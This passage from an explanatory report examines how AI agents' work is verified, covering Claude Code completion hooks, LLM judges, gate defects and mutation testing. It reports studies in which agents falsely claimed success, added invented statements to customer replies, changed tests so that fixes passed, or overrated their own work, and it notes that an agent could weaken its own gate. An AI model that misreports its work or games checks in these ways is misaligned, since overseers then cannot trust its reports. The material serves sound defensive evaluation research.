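Claude Code users can build a simple gate with hooks, which are scripts or other handlers that run automatically at set points in a session. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes two hooks that suit delegated work.

`TaskCompleted` runs when an agent marks an item on its task list as completed, or when a member of an agent team ends its turn with tasks still in progress. The script receives the task's number and title, and sometimes a description. If it ends with exit code 2, the task stays open and the agent receives the script's error message. This short script blocks completion until a JavaScript project's tests pass:

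```bash
#!/bin/bash
if ! npm test 2>&1; then
  echo "The tests fail, so this task stays open." >&2
  exit 2
fi
exit 0
```

The agent sees only the line about the task staying open, so it has to run the tests again to find out what failed. A better script would list the failing tests in that message.

`SubagentStop` runs when a subagent finishes, whether or not it used a task list. The script receives the subagent's last message and the location of its transcript. For the invoice job, the script could compare subagent A's table with the 40 file names and, if any were missing, return a "block" decision that lists the missing files. Claude Code would then keep A running and give it that list as its next instruction.

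Both hooks can let a task through when the check itself malfunctions. Exit code 2 blocks completion, but a script that crashes, ends with the more usual error code 1, or runs past its time limit (ten minutes by default) normally lets the task through. Users can prevent this for many other hooks by setting `onFailure` to "block", but the setting has no effect on completion hooks. Anthropic explains that blocking would send the agent back to work, and the agent can't repair a hook that won't run. That reasoning is sound, but it means Claude Code treats an inconclusive check as a pass. A script can avoid some of these cases by setting a shorter time limit for the tests and returning exit code 2 if they don't finish.

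Run limits can also end an agent's work before it passes its check. After stop hooks have sent an agent back eight times in a row, Claude Code ends the turn even if the check still fails. The count resets whenever the agent calls a tool, so the limit prevents a stuck loop but doesn't cap the total number of attempts. Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks*, a guide for developers building their own agents on the same software, adds that hooks may not run when an agent reaches its turn limit. An orchestrator should therefore treat a subagent's work as unverified unless a pass was recorded.

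The worker may also be able to change the gate. A project's hooks can be in a settings file in the project folder, alongside the tests and the file that defines what `npm test` runs. An agent with permission to edit that folder could weaken any of them, perhaps while trying to fix a failing test. Administrators can put hooks in centrally managed settings that users and projects can't switch off, but the tests need separate protection. If a check is in the same repository as the work, Bhardwaj and colleagues describe it as a convention, because the harness doesn't enforce its independence.

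### Gates across several agents

*Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes a system in which a coordinator routes tasks to specialized agents. To report a task complete, an agent submits a structured claim with evidence, and a separate verifier decides whether to accept the claim.

The verifier can read the work but not change it. If it repaired a faulty patch and then recorded a success, the log would no longer show whether the worker's version had passed. The verifier accepts a claim only if 11 conditions hold, including sufficient evidence, a clear owner and up-to-date information about the task. It refuses the claim if information is missing or ambiguous, and the coordinator can't mark a task complete when the worker reported only partial work.

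| Outcome | Meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Success | All the conditions hold | The system reports the task as complete |
| Blocked | The claim isn't acceptable yet, but the task can recover | Someone must own the repair and name the next action before another check |
| Failed | This line of work can't safely continue | The work stops, or a person reviews whether to undo it |
| Skipped | The check didn't release the task, and the system hasn't yet chosen a next step | The claim stays unaccepted until it does |

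The case study reports that 99.5% of checks with a known outcome ended in success. This is very weak evidence that the gate works, because 1,784 of the 1,801 recorded checks came from tests, drills and other activity outside production. In the 17 checks from real work, the verifier accepted nine claims and blocked eight. The records give only a generic reason for the blocked cases, so they don't show what was wrong.

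Nguyen and Tran acknowledge that they didn't measure how many tasks succeeded, how the system would have performed without the gate, whether recovery worked, or how much time and money the checks took. Their design clearly specifies who may accept work and what they must record, but the study provides no evidence that a team with this gate finishes more tasks correctly.

Orzechowski and colleagues also don't test a job with several gated stages. They suggest that each stage could wait for the one before it to pass, and they list three open problems: how to divide a deadline among stages, how to undo effects already in progress, and how to recover when a fault crosses from one stage to another. All three could arise in the invoice job. Extra attempts by subagent A use up time that B needs. If someone finds an error in A's table after B has loaded it into the ledger, the wrong ledger entries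 would have to be corrected and the summary C wrote from them replaced, in addition to sending the table back to A.

The reliability of a chain of gates is also hard to predict from the reliability of each stage. *Maat* (2026), which describes a system that checks work at the handoffs between agents, points out that agents reuse earlier agents' output. Their failures therefore aren't independent, so multiplying the stages' success rates gives only a rough estimate of the chain's reliability.

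Cuadron and Gupta provide some indirect evidence that checks between stages help. In their chains, each request went to a new conversation with no information about the earlier ones, much like a new subagent. After one unnoticed mistake, the next request's failure rate rose by an average of 18 percentage points, partly because the requests that followed mistakes were harder. When the agent had repaired the mistake, the next request failed no more often than it would have on code that had passed from the start. However, the requests came one at a time, and the hidden tests came from the projects' own developers, whereas most orchestrators have no such tests.

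Sending work back to an earlier stage can also create an endless loop. Suppose B rejects A's table, A changes it, and B fails again and sends it back, which gives both tasks a fresh set of attempts. If each task has its own limit on repairs, two tasks can keep restoring each other's attempts forever. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that a run will end if, among other conditions, all the tasks share one limit on repairs. With at most *m*ᵢ attempts for task *i* and at most *R* repairs for the whole job, the total number of attempts can't exceed (*R* + 1) × Σ*m*ᵢ. For three tasks with three attempts each and two repairs in all, the maximum is 27, which a user can work out before approving the run.

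The proof concerns whether the system stops. A related proof shows that no task in the researchers' system can be marked done without a recorded verdict. Neither proof shows that the verdict was correct, and the researchers haven't compared their system with any other agent framework.

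## Using language models as checkers

Some acceptance conditions are hard to write as a program, such as whether the finance team would find subagent C's summary clear. A language model can read the summary and answer that question, though its answer may be wrong. How much to trust the answer depends on what the model sees and whether it can test anything itself.

| Design | What the model receives | Use in the invoice job | Main weakness |
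|---|---|---|---|
| Result-only judge | The task and the final result | Reads C's summary | Can't see skipped steps or bad inputs |
| Trace judge | The task and the record of the run | Looks through A's tool calls for unread files | The trace may not show the final state |
| Verifying agent | The task, the result, and tools for running tests | Opens the folder and compares it with A's table | Slow, and may run the wrong test |

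### Judging the reply or judging the steps

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) compared the two kinds of judge on the same runs. A scripted agent handled requests at a simulated support desk without making mistakes, and a program then inserted faults. This produced 100 correct runs and 300 runs with one known fault each. Four of the six types of fault, such as issuing a refund without first checking that the customer was eligible, left the agent's final reply unchanged.

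A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these hidden faults, depending on the type. It hadn't detected any of them, because its input was identical to that of the matching correct run, which it flagged just as often. It flagged many replies that announced a refund, so it scored best on the faults that occur only in refund cases. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting a judge's flag rate on the matching correct runs from its flag rate on the faulty ones, which gives zero for the hidden faults.

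The same model flagged all 200 hidden faults and none of the 100 correct runs when it saw every step and was told to check each one. The instructions mattered as well as the evidence. When the model saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, the gap between the share of faults flagged and the share of correct runs flagged fell from 100 to 69 percentage points.

The step-checking judge was much worse at checking what the agent told the customer. In 50 runs, the agent followed the procedure and then added an invented statement, for example that it had canceled a subscription. The judge caught only nine, eight of which contained the same sentence about a voucher. In 11 of the 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented statement in its explanation and accepted it. This is a serious weakness in a judge of completion reports, because false reports appear in the agent's reply to the customer.

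Mohammadi used two small models that run on a single workstation as judges. The smaller one had a detection rate of 99%, but it was useless because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs. Stronger judges may do better, but no judge can find a fault that leaves the judge's input unchanged.

### Advani's test of judges on false success

Advani tested whether judges can recognize false completions, termed "false success" in the study. The study used 9,876 customer-service runs from τ²-bench, by eight model families, and 1,879 runs from AppWorld. The benchmarks' programs had already determined which runs succeeded.

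Advani sorted the 1,730 failed τ²-bench runs by searching the agent's last message in each for set phrases. Phrases such as "successfully" or "has been" counted as false success, while "I cannot" or a transfer to a human counted as honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as ambiguous.

| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
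| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

Telecom users can see for themselves whether their phone works. Advani suggests that this may discourage false claims, but telecom is the only such domain, and it differs from the others in many ways.

The labels are reasonably consistent. A person who read 200 of the runs labeled as false success or honest failure agreed with 91.5% of the labels. But the phrases don't show which part of a message is false. An agent that changes a booking to the wrong date and truthfully says that the booking "has been updated" could get the same label as one that changed nothing.

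AppWorld avoids the problem of wording because its agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish. Advani looked at 1,879 failed runs from two agent designs that sometimes reported failure. The agents had reported success in 1,425 of these runs (75.8%). The models were old, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, so this figure may not apply to current agents.

Advani scored the judges by AUROC, which on τ²-bench is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

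| | Best judge | Simple text classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench: false success against real success | 0.64 | About 0.83 |
| AppWorld: false success against honest failure | 0.54 | 0.95 |

Five language models judged a sample of about 300 τ²-bench runs under five prompts. The best result came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's last message removed. Giving it the benchmark's list of expected actions didn't help. Small statistical classifiers, trained on labeled runs, did better using counts of words and word pairs.

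Advani attributes this to judges treating confident wording as evidence of completion. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated honest failures 0.27 to 0.36 points more suspicious than runs that ended with a confident claim. The wording is probably part of the explanation, but an agent that says it can't process a refund also gives the judge good reason to conclude that the task failed. Removing the last message improved four of the five judges, but none scored above 0.64, so they had trouble with the rest of the trace too.

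The AppWorld scores don't show how well a checker can tell a real success from a false one, because every run in that comparison had failed. A perfect judge would have answered "not complete" each time and scored 0.5. The classifier learned to predict which failed agents would report success, but a harness can already read that report in the database.

Advani also reports that when each flagged 10% of τ²-bench runs, the classifier caught 72% of false successes and the best judge caught 13%. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs but about 45% of the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of runs would catch at most about 22% of the false successes.

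The classifiers are still cheap and useful for choosing runs for a person to review, as Advani recommends. At the 10% setting, half the flagged runs were false alarms. A classifier trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored only about 0.69. It needed 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new domain to reach about 0.8.

### Why judges make opposite errors

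Advani's judges had trouble recognizing failures, whereas the trace judge in Orzechowski and colleagues' trials rejected most of the finished work. The studies used different tasks and prompts, so they can't show what caused the difference, but there are several likely reasons.

Traces often contain too little evidence to settle the question. A strict judge refuses when it sees no proof of success, and a lenient one accepts when it sees no proof of failure, so the two can disagree about the same trace. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists several reasons why judges reject finished work:

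- The change isn't visible, as when an agent deletes a database entry.
- The trace contains no explicit confirmation of an action such as posting or deleting.
- The judge relies on the last screenshot and overlooks earlier evidence.
- The judge applies stricter criteria than the task requires.

The form of the judge's answer also matters. Advani's judges had to say whether the task was complete and how confident they were. Orzechowski and colleagues also allowed their judge to give no verdict, which they treated as a refusal. If they had treated it as a pass, the judge would have accepted 35 of the 40 finished deletions and 9 of the 16 unfinished ones, instead of none.

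Forcing a judge to choose would only hide the uncertainty, so a gate that relies on one still needs its separate "undetermined" verdict.

### Choosing among several attempts

Many studies of model checkers test an easier task, picking the best of several attempts. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) improved how judges score attempts for this purpose. A judge that gives whole-number scores often gives two attempts the same score. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, this happened in 26.7% of comparisons.

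Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible one. An ordinary judge keeps only the most likely score, but LLM-as-a-Verifier averages them all. If the model gives 16 a probability of 60% and 15 a probability of 40%, the result is 15.6. The method then averages over *K* repeated evaluations and *C* separate criteria:

*R* = (1 / *CK*) Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g *p*(*v*_g) *φ*(*v*_g)

Here *p*(*v*_g) is the probability of score *v*_g in that evaluation, and *φ*(*v*_g) is that score's numerical value. The three criteria for coding tasks are whether the attempt meets the requirements, whether its output has the right form, and whether its logs are free of errors.

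Finer scores break ties, but not always correctly. In one pair of attempts to speed up a database query, a judge using a five-point scale gave both attempts the same score in 88 of 100 trials and scored the correct one higher in the other 12. The method with finer scores scored the correct attempt higher 77 times and the wrong one higher 23 times.

Choosing among five attempts in this way raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.1% to 86.5%. Always choosing the best attempt would have reached 92.1%. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repairs, the rate rose from 76.1% to 78.2%, out of a possible 84.4%. These gains are useful, but the method always picks an attempt, even if all of them failed. To use it to check whether a task is complete, a developer would need to set a minimum score and test how often unfinished work exceeds it.

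*MAS-ProVe* (Venkataramani, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea inside multi-agent systems. It tested six existing systems, including one in which agents debate and others that redesign their own workflow, on two sets of competition math problems and one set of research questions. At each step, the system generated three candidates and a checker chose which one to continue with. A step was either one agent's output or a whole round of work by the team.

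They compared three kinds of checker: a general-purpose judge (GPT-5-mini), a reward model trained to score finished answers, and a process reward model trained to score intermediate steps. They tried each in 36 combinations of system, step size and problem set. The table shows how often a system's average score was higher with the checker than without it.

| Checker | Average score rose |
|---|---|
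| General-purpose judge | 29 of 36 |
| Reward model | 22 of 36 |
| Process reward model | 16 of 36 |

Venkataramani and colleagues conclude that checking intermediate steps doesn't consistently help. The debate system's score on one set of math problems rose from 74.1% to 81.1% when the judge checked each agent, but fell to 72.7% when it checked each round. No step size was best for every system.

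The judge performed better than that conclusion suggests, but the evidence is weak. Each result averages only three runs, many of the gains are smaller than the variation between runs, and the systems with a checker also generated three candidates per step instead of one. Checking mainly helped systems succeed more reliably on problems they already solved some of the time, and rarely helped with problems they had never solved.

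### Checkers that run their own tests

A verifying agent can look for evidence that the worker didn't record. *Harness design for long-running application development* (March 2026) explains how the evaluator does this in Anthropic's application harness, which also includes a planner and a worker agent called the generator.

The evaluator clicks through the running application in a browser and tests the server and database. It then grades the work on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below a fixed threshold, the work fails and the generator receives a detailed list of problems.

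When the harness built a music production program, the evaluator found several features that appeared in the interface but didn't work. Users couldn't move clips along the timeline, and the recording button switched on and off without capturing any sound. A judge looking at a screenshot could easily have missed both problems. But the evaluator couldn't hear the music, so it was less useful for judging how it sounded.

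Anthropic separated the evaluator from the agent doing the work because agents tended to praise their own work, even when it was plainly mediocre. The separate evaluator was also too lenient at first. It would find a real problem, decide it wasn't important and approve the work. The developer repeatedly read the evaluator's logs, looked for judgments that seemed wrong and revised its instructions. Several rounds of this made the evaluator much better, but it still missed bugs in features it hadn't tested thoroughly. These are one developer's observations from a few builds, without a controlled comparison.

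Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, propose a more formal design that divides the checking among six model roles:

1. An extractor turns the worker's record and answer into a set of separate claims.
2. A compiler writes the conditions that the final result must meet. It sees the task and basic information about the starting files, but nothing the worker produced, so the worker can't redefine the task as something easier.
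3. A critic looks for a bad result that would meet the conditions, or a good one that would not.
4. For each condition, an oracle proposes a test, an executor runs it, and a judger reviews whether the test was adequate.

An ordinary program then combines the findings into a verdict. A crashed or missing test never counts as a pass, and the worker's own record isn't enough to verify the final result.

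Sun and colleagues tested the system on 445 recorded Terminal-Bench traces, five for each of 89 tasks. They reran the recorded commands to rebuild each final environment, and the verifier ranked the five attempts at each task. Choosing among attempts mattered only for the 36 tasks with both passing and failing attempts.

| Method | All 89 tasks | The 36 mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-as-a-Verifier with the same model | 74 | 24 |
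| LLM-as-a-Verifier, best reported version | About 78 | About 28 |
| Agent-as-a-Verifier | 80 | 30 |

The researchers counted a task as solved if a passing attempt ranked highest, even when it tied with a failing one, which favored the verifier. The verifier beat the best reported version of LLM-as-a-Verifier by only about two tasks.

The verifier also helped agents while they worked by giving them specific counterexamples to their claims. The number of tasks solved rose from 63 to 73 of 87 on Terminal-Bench, from 37 to 45 of 50 security tasks, and from 8 to 11 of 12 hard math problems. Sun and colleagues ran each task only once with the verifier and once without it. Verification made the work take about ten times as long, and they didn't test whether an agent without the verifier would have improved as much with the extra time.

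In one case, the verifier found an error that the benchmark had missed. The task was to write a fast routine for a matrix calculation, and every answer the routine gave had to pass a stated test. The benchmark accepted the routine after trying it on a few ordinary matrices. The verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one, with entries of very different sizes, for which the routine's answer failed the test. It saved that matrix, so anyone could repeat the check.

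### What makes a checker independent

Having a model check its work in a separate conversation removes one source of bias. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate code changes they had written. When the change appeared in a new conversation, the ratings separated working from faulty code almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated a change from its previous turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the change in the same turn. The models' main error was overrating faulty code. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, so hiding the author's name is no substitute for starting a new conversation.

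A model can still miss its own mistakes when it checks its work in a new conversation. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checked wrong answers to questions about medical images in a fresh context, without being told which model had produced them. They were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers.

Using a different model for the check should therefore help, though perhaps less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. This was more common when the models came from the same developer or were more accurate. A stronger worker can also be harder to check. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that strong models tend to carry an early mistake through an otherwise coherent solution, while weak models tend to contradict themselves,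 which a checker can spot.

Shared blind spots also limit the value of repeating a check. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) treats the chance of a false accept as varying from error to error. Suppose a checker always accepts 20% of a worker's errors and has a 10% chance of accepting each of the others. One check accepts 28% of the errors. Three fully independent checks would all accept only about 2%, but here all three accept just over 20%. Mohammadi saw the same pattern when taking a majority vote of three judgments. For 32 of the 42 invented statements that the vote missed, none of the three judgments had flagged a problem. It is therefore better to test a checker on the actual worker's mistakes, since errors written for a test may be easier to catch.

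Separate evidence matters most when the worker's account is wrong. Suppose a reviewer in the invoice job receives only A's summary and the 40-row table, which contains three invented amounts. Using a new conversation or a different model wouldn't reveal the error, because the reviewer would still need the original invoices to check the amounts.

Even a verifying agent can make the mistake of checking a worker's result against evidence the worker produced. In one of Sun and colleagues' tasks, the worker had to rank documents by their similarity to a query and save the fifth. The worker ranked them incorrectly, and the verifier relied on that ranking to confirm the answer. A stronger model used as the verifier declined to verify the result fully. However, both models approved a faulty database recovery after comparing the output with a database the worker had repaired. To catch that error,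 the verifier would have needed evidence from before the repair, such as a copy of the original files stored where the worker couldn't change it.

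## How checks accept unfinished work, and how to measure it

A checker's rates of false accepts and false rejects determine how reliable its "accepted" status is. Small error rates add up when a job has many stages or allows many retries.

### From error rates to finished jobs

Let *q* be the chance that an attempt is correct, *a* the chance that the checker accepts an incorrect attempt, and *b* the chance that it rejects a correct one. Every attempt then falls into one of four groups:

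| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct attempt | *q*(1 − *b*) | *qb* |
| Incorrect attempt | (1 − *q*)*a* | (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*) |

The share of accepted work that is correct is the top left entry divided by the total of the "accepts" column:

*q*(1 − *b*) / (*q*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *q*)*a*)

Suppose a worker is right 70% of the time, and its checker accepts 10% of incorrect attempts and rejects 5% of correct ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 700 are correct and the checker accepts 665 of them. It also accepts 30 of the 300 incorrect attempts, so 665 of the 695 accepted attempts (95.7%) are correct.

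If a job has ten such stages and the errors are independent, the probability that all ten accepted results are correct is 0.957¹⁰, or about 64%. Without checks, the probability is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%.

The 64% covers only jobs that get through all ten stages, and few would do so without retries. With up to three attempts per stage, about 75 out of 100 jobs get through, of which about 48 are correct at every stage and 27 have an undetected error. The other 25 stop because a stage runs out of attempts.

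| *q* | *a* | *b* | Accepted work that is correct | Ten accepted stages all correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 95.7% | 64% |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 97.8% | 80% |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 | 95.9% | 66% |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 80.3% | 11% |

Halving the false-accept rate helps much more here than eliminating false rejects, which mainly waste time and money. In the last row, the same checker gives much less assurance because the worker is weak.

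These figures assume that every stage has the same error rates, that a mistake in one stage doesn't make later mistakes more likely, and that the checker's errors at different stages are unrelated. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) makes a similar independence assumption when it multiplies the reliability of each stage's check. Bhardwaj and colleagues expect this assumption to fail in practice because stages reuse one another's output and gates in the same project often share an author. If each stage's accepted result is correct in 95.7% of completed jobs, all ten could be correct in 57% to 96% of those jobs, depending on how the errors are linked.

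### When retries make things worse

Retries didn't reduce accuracy in the example above because each new attempt had the same 70% chance of being right. But a worker that has misunderstood a task may get it wrong every time, and each retry then gives the checker another chance to accept a wrong result. The probability that this happens within *m* attempts is 1 − (1 − *a*)^*m*. With *a* = 0.1, this is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, for three attempts and 65% for ten. The formula assumes that the checker's errors are independent across attempts. A fixed program that rejects a wrong file once will reject it every time, so with such a checker, retries add risk only when the worker submits something different.

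If the worker instead always succeeds on 70% of tasks and always fails on the other 30%, 95.7% of accepted work is still correct with one attempt per task. With three attempts, this falls to 89.6%, and the chance that ten accepted stages are all correct falls from 64% to 33%. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that a record of a pass looks the same whether the system allowed one attempt or ten, so a reported reliability figure means little without the retry limit.

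In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied models that generate solutions until one passes a test. More attempts can't reduce the chance that the test accepts a wrong solution, so accuracy is limited however much computing power is available. With a penalty for each wrong solution accepted, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

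Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, measured this overfitting on 449 repair tasks from real Python projects. A model wrote a fix and a test based on the problem report. If the fix failed the test, the model could revise either one for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then ran hidden tests from the projects' developers on the fixes.

| Model | Wrong among fixes that passed at once | Wrong among fixes that passed after retries |
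|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 of 229 (21.8%) | 14 of 22 (63.6%) |
| GPT-4o | 58 of 176 (33.0%) | 13 of 22 (59.1%) |

The tasks that needed retries were probably harder, so retrying may not explain the whole difference. The models are also old. Still, a pass after several failures was much weaker evidence of a correct fix than a pass on the first attempt. In four of Claude's 22 late passes, the model had changed either the test alone or both the test and the code.

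### Four defects in gates

The formulas treat false accepts as random, but many come from a specific fault in the gate. Bhardwaj and colleagues looked for such faults in the gates of their own catalogue of agent tasks, which they call loops. The tasks range from balancing a ledger to completing a legal document, and each gate runs without a language model.

One fault is a check that passes when the thing it checks is missing. In the ledger task, the worker received transactions that didn't balance, and the gate tested whether debits equaled credits and whether every transaction had a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so a worker could pass by deleting every transaction. The repaired gate also confirms that none of the original transactions has disappeared. In the invoice job, an empty table would pass a check that every amount in A's table appears in its source file, so A's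 acceptance condition also requires one row per file.

A checker can also miss an item because of how it searches. Another gate was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it built its search pattern from a list of known law reports and missed citations to any report not on the list. It passed a document containing an invented case because it found no invalid citations.

A second fault is checking structure but not content. One gate checked that a privacy policy had certain headings but not that there was any text under them, so a policy with only headings passed.

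A third fault is relying on a value supplied by whatever is under test. Comparing A's invoice table with its own total has this fault, because A controls both. Bhardwaj and colleagues found three faults of this kind in their harness and its tests. For example, the harness required a gate to give a reason for every pass. It checked whether the reason was blank by calling a function that the gate could redefine, so a gate could supply an empty reason and a function that returned "looks-fine". The solution is to use a value that the party under test can't control, such as the control total in the invoice job.

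The fourth fault is putting a requirement in the worker's instructions but not in the gate. The ledger task's prompt prohibited deleting rows, but nothing checked whether the worker had deleted any. *SWE-Gate* (2026) shows that instructions alone are often not enough. It gave coding agents the constraints a code reviewer would apply, then tested compliance with them separately from whether the code worked. Of 644 patches that passed the functional tests, 221 (34.3%) failed the constraint tests.

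The opposite mistake wastes attempts, because a worker can fail for breaking a rule it never received. Two of the seven programs that Bhardwaj and colleagues used to launch agents left the list of forbidden actions out of the prompts they assembled.

### Testing a gate with damaged outputs

To estimate a gate's error rates, a developer needs outputs already known to be good or bad. Mutation testing, a method from the 1970s, creates bad ones by making deliberate changes to something that works. Bhardwaj and colleagues adapted it for gates:

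1. They start with an output that the gate has accepted.
2. A program damages copies of it, for example by emptying a file or replacing its contents with filler text. It also makes harmless changes to other copies.
3. The type of change determines whether each copy counts as defective or acceptable, before the gate sees it.
4. The gate checks every copy. The share of defective copies it accepts estimates *a*, and the share of acceptable copies it rejects estimates *b*.

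The faults used to test a gate must not depend on the gate, because someone who writes both will tend to choose faults that the gate already catches. An automated test therefore scans the code of the program that introduces the faults, and fails if that program imports a gate, reads a checker's code, treats a named task differently or runs another program. This blocks the obvious ways for the program to depend on a gate, but the programmers' knowledge of the gates can still influence which faults they choose.

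A developer also can't drop cases from the count by assuming that any damage the gate accepts is harmless. That would remove every false accept and give any gate an error rate of zero.

Simple damage can't reproduce every fault, so Bhardwaj and colleagues had five coding agents write another 38 bad outputs. The agents saw each task's purpose and an accepted output, but not the checker. They tried to meet the literal requirement while defeating its purpose. One edit split a password into two pieces of text so that a search for passwords wouldn't find it. Another specified a version of a software package that had never been released. These outputs exposed 16 defects, including four in a task that the first method couldn't test because the task's requirement linked two files.

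### From no false accepts to 23.3%

Bhardwaj and colleagues report finding 47 defective gates, but their breakdown lists 47 test cases, which they kept to catch the faults if they returned. Some gates may therefore be counted more than once, and not every case is a false accept. In 20 cases a gate accepted bad work, and in another 14 it still did so after a partial repair. In 11 the gate reported that it couldn't run when it should have rejected the output, and in two it rejected good work.

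After the repairs, the gates accepted none of the 209 damaged outputs. The researchers then tested the same gates on a new kind of damage that kept an output's structure but removed its content. It produced documents with headings but no text, and program functions that did nothing.

| Test set | Damaged outputs accepted | Acceptable outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original damage, after repairs | 0 of 209 | 0 of 62 |
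| New damage, same gates | 14 of 60 (23.3%) | 0 of 35 |

The first result shows only that the repaired gates caught the kinds of damage that had guided the repairs. Three of the 14 new false accepts were legal documents with empty sections. The researchers had already found and fixed the same fault in a gate for operating instructions but hadn't applied the fix to three similar gates.

The new set originally had 67 damaged outputs, of which the gates accepted 21. The researchers reviewed all 21 and removed seven because the change hadn't broken the requirement. For example, one task banned fixed delays in tests, and emptying the test functions removed the delays. Deciding what counts as damage therefore takes some care, even when a program makes the changes.

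The main measurement covers 57 of the 69 tasks in the catalogue, which leaves out 12. The paper sometimes says that it excluded 11, and the reasons it lists also account for only 11. The test with new damage covers 54 tasks.

A more serious limitation is that Bhardwaj and colleagues chose the tasks, designed the mechanical damage and wrote the gates they tested, so neither 0% nor 23.3% is an estimate of how often other people's gates fail. The 23.3% figure also depends on the kind of damage and comes from only 60 cases, which gives a 95% interval of 14.4% to 35.4%.

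The measuring software had faults too. At first it could run only one type of gate and silently skipped 24 tasks. Later, 84 of 233 altered outputs were left out of the count because gates reported that they couldn't run. Both faults made the error rate look better by excluding difficult cases, so a test of a gate should also report how many cases received no verdict.

### The same method on other checkers

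In *Measuring the Checker*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) tested a checker they hadn't written. It is the official check for KernelBench, a public benchmark for programs that run on graphics processors. It feeds random numbers to a program and compares the output with a reference, allowing for small differences. The researchers put faults into correct programs for 188 problems and kept the 7,384 faults that at least one valid input could reveal. The check missed 1,248 of them, or 16.9%.

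The miss rate varied widely by type of fault. The check missed 8.7% of arithmetic faults, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, but 78.6% of faults in numerical precision. In one problem, the correct output values averaged 0.0000025, but the check allowed errors of up to 0.01, so a program that returned only zeros passed.

The official random inputs were all between 0 and 1, so adding more of them wouldn't have helped. For instance, they can't show whether a program correctly replaces negative numbers with zero. Two well-chosen inputs per problem caught 98.0% of the faults, compared with 83.1% for the five official ones. The two chosen inputs caught 94.8% of the faults that hadn't been used to choose them. Harsher inputs can also lead a test to reject correct programs, since these may round large numbers differently. One reconstructed test method rejected correct programs 107 times.

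Some checkers do much better. *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark for editing office documents, reports that its checkers caught 174 of 180 inserted errors. A manual review of 128 verdicts found three false accepts and three false rejects.

A developer could test the gate on A's invoice table in the same way:

| Change to a correct table of 40 rows | Correct verdict | The gate's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one row | Reject | Reject |
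| Delete every row | Reject | Reject |
| Replace one total with the subtotal | Reject | Accept |
| Put the rows in a different order | Accept | Accept |
| Write $1,900.00 as 1900 | Accept | Reject, if the gate compares the text exactly |

These five changes reveal one false accept and one possible false reject, but they are far too few to estimate a rate. If a gate accepts none of *n* damaged outputs, the upper end of the 95% interval that Bhardwaj and colleagues use is about 3.84 / (*n* + 3.84). This is 1.8% for 209 outputs, and lowering it to 1% would take about 380 outputs with no false accepts. The result would still apply only to the kinds of damage in the test.

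### Adding a model judge to a gate

Some requirements need a model judge, whose accuracy is uncertain. Bhardwaj and colleagues' rule is to accept work only if both the judge and an ordinary program pass it, so that adding the judge doesn't raise the false-accept rate.

Let *D* be the set of outputs that the program accepts and *J* the set that the judge accepts. The combined gate accepts only outputs in both sets, *D* ∩ *J*. Every incorrect output in *D* ∩ *J* is also in *D*, so the combined gate can't accept more incorrect outputs than the program alone. It also rejects every correct output that the program rejects, and the judge may reject others, so false rejects can't fall and may rise.

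When both the program and the judge must approve an output, even a bad judge can't let through work that the program rejected. If someone hides text in the output that persuades the judge to approve it, the output still has to pass the program. If either checker's approval is enough, a fooled judge can override the program's rejection, so the harness doesn't allow that combination.

However, the rule doesn't guarantee that a larger share of accepted work will be correct. In the earlier example, adding a judge that catches no incorrect work but rejects another 20% of the correct attempts would leave the false-accept rate at 10% and raise the false-reject rate to 25%. Out of 1,000 attempts, the gate would then accept 525 correct and 30 incorrect ones, so the correct share would fall from 95.7% to 94.6%. The proof also covers only a fixed set of outputs. If the judge rejects a correct result,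 the worker might replace it with a wrong one that both checkers accept.

### Benchmark tests that accepted wrong patches

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 repair tasks that developers widely use to compare coding agents. An agent receives a problem report and a project's code, and its patch must pass tests the agent isn't given. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) audited those tests by generating stronger ones. A model first wrote tests for relevant code that the existing tests didn't run. It then wrote plausible but incorrect patches, and further tests to reject them.

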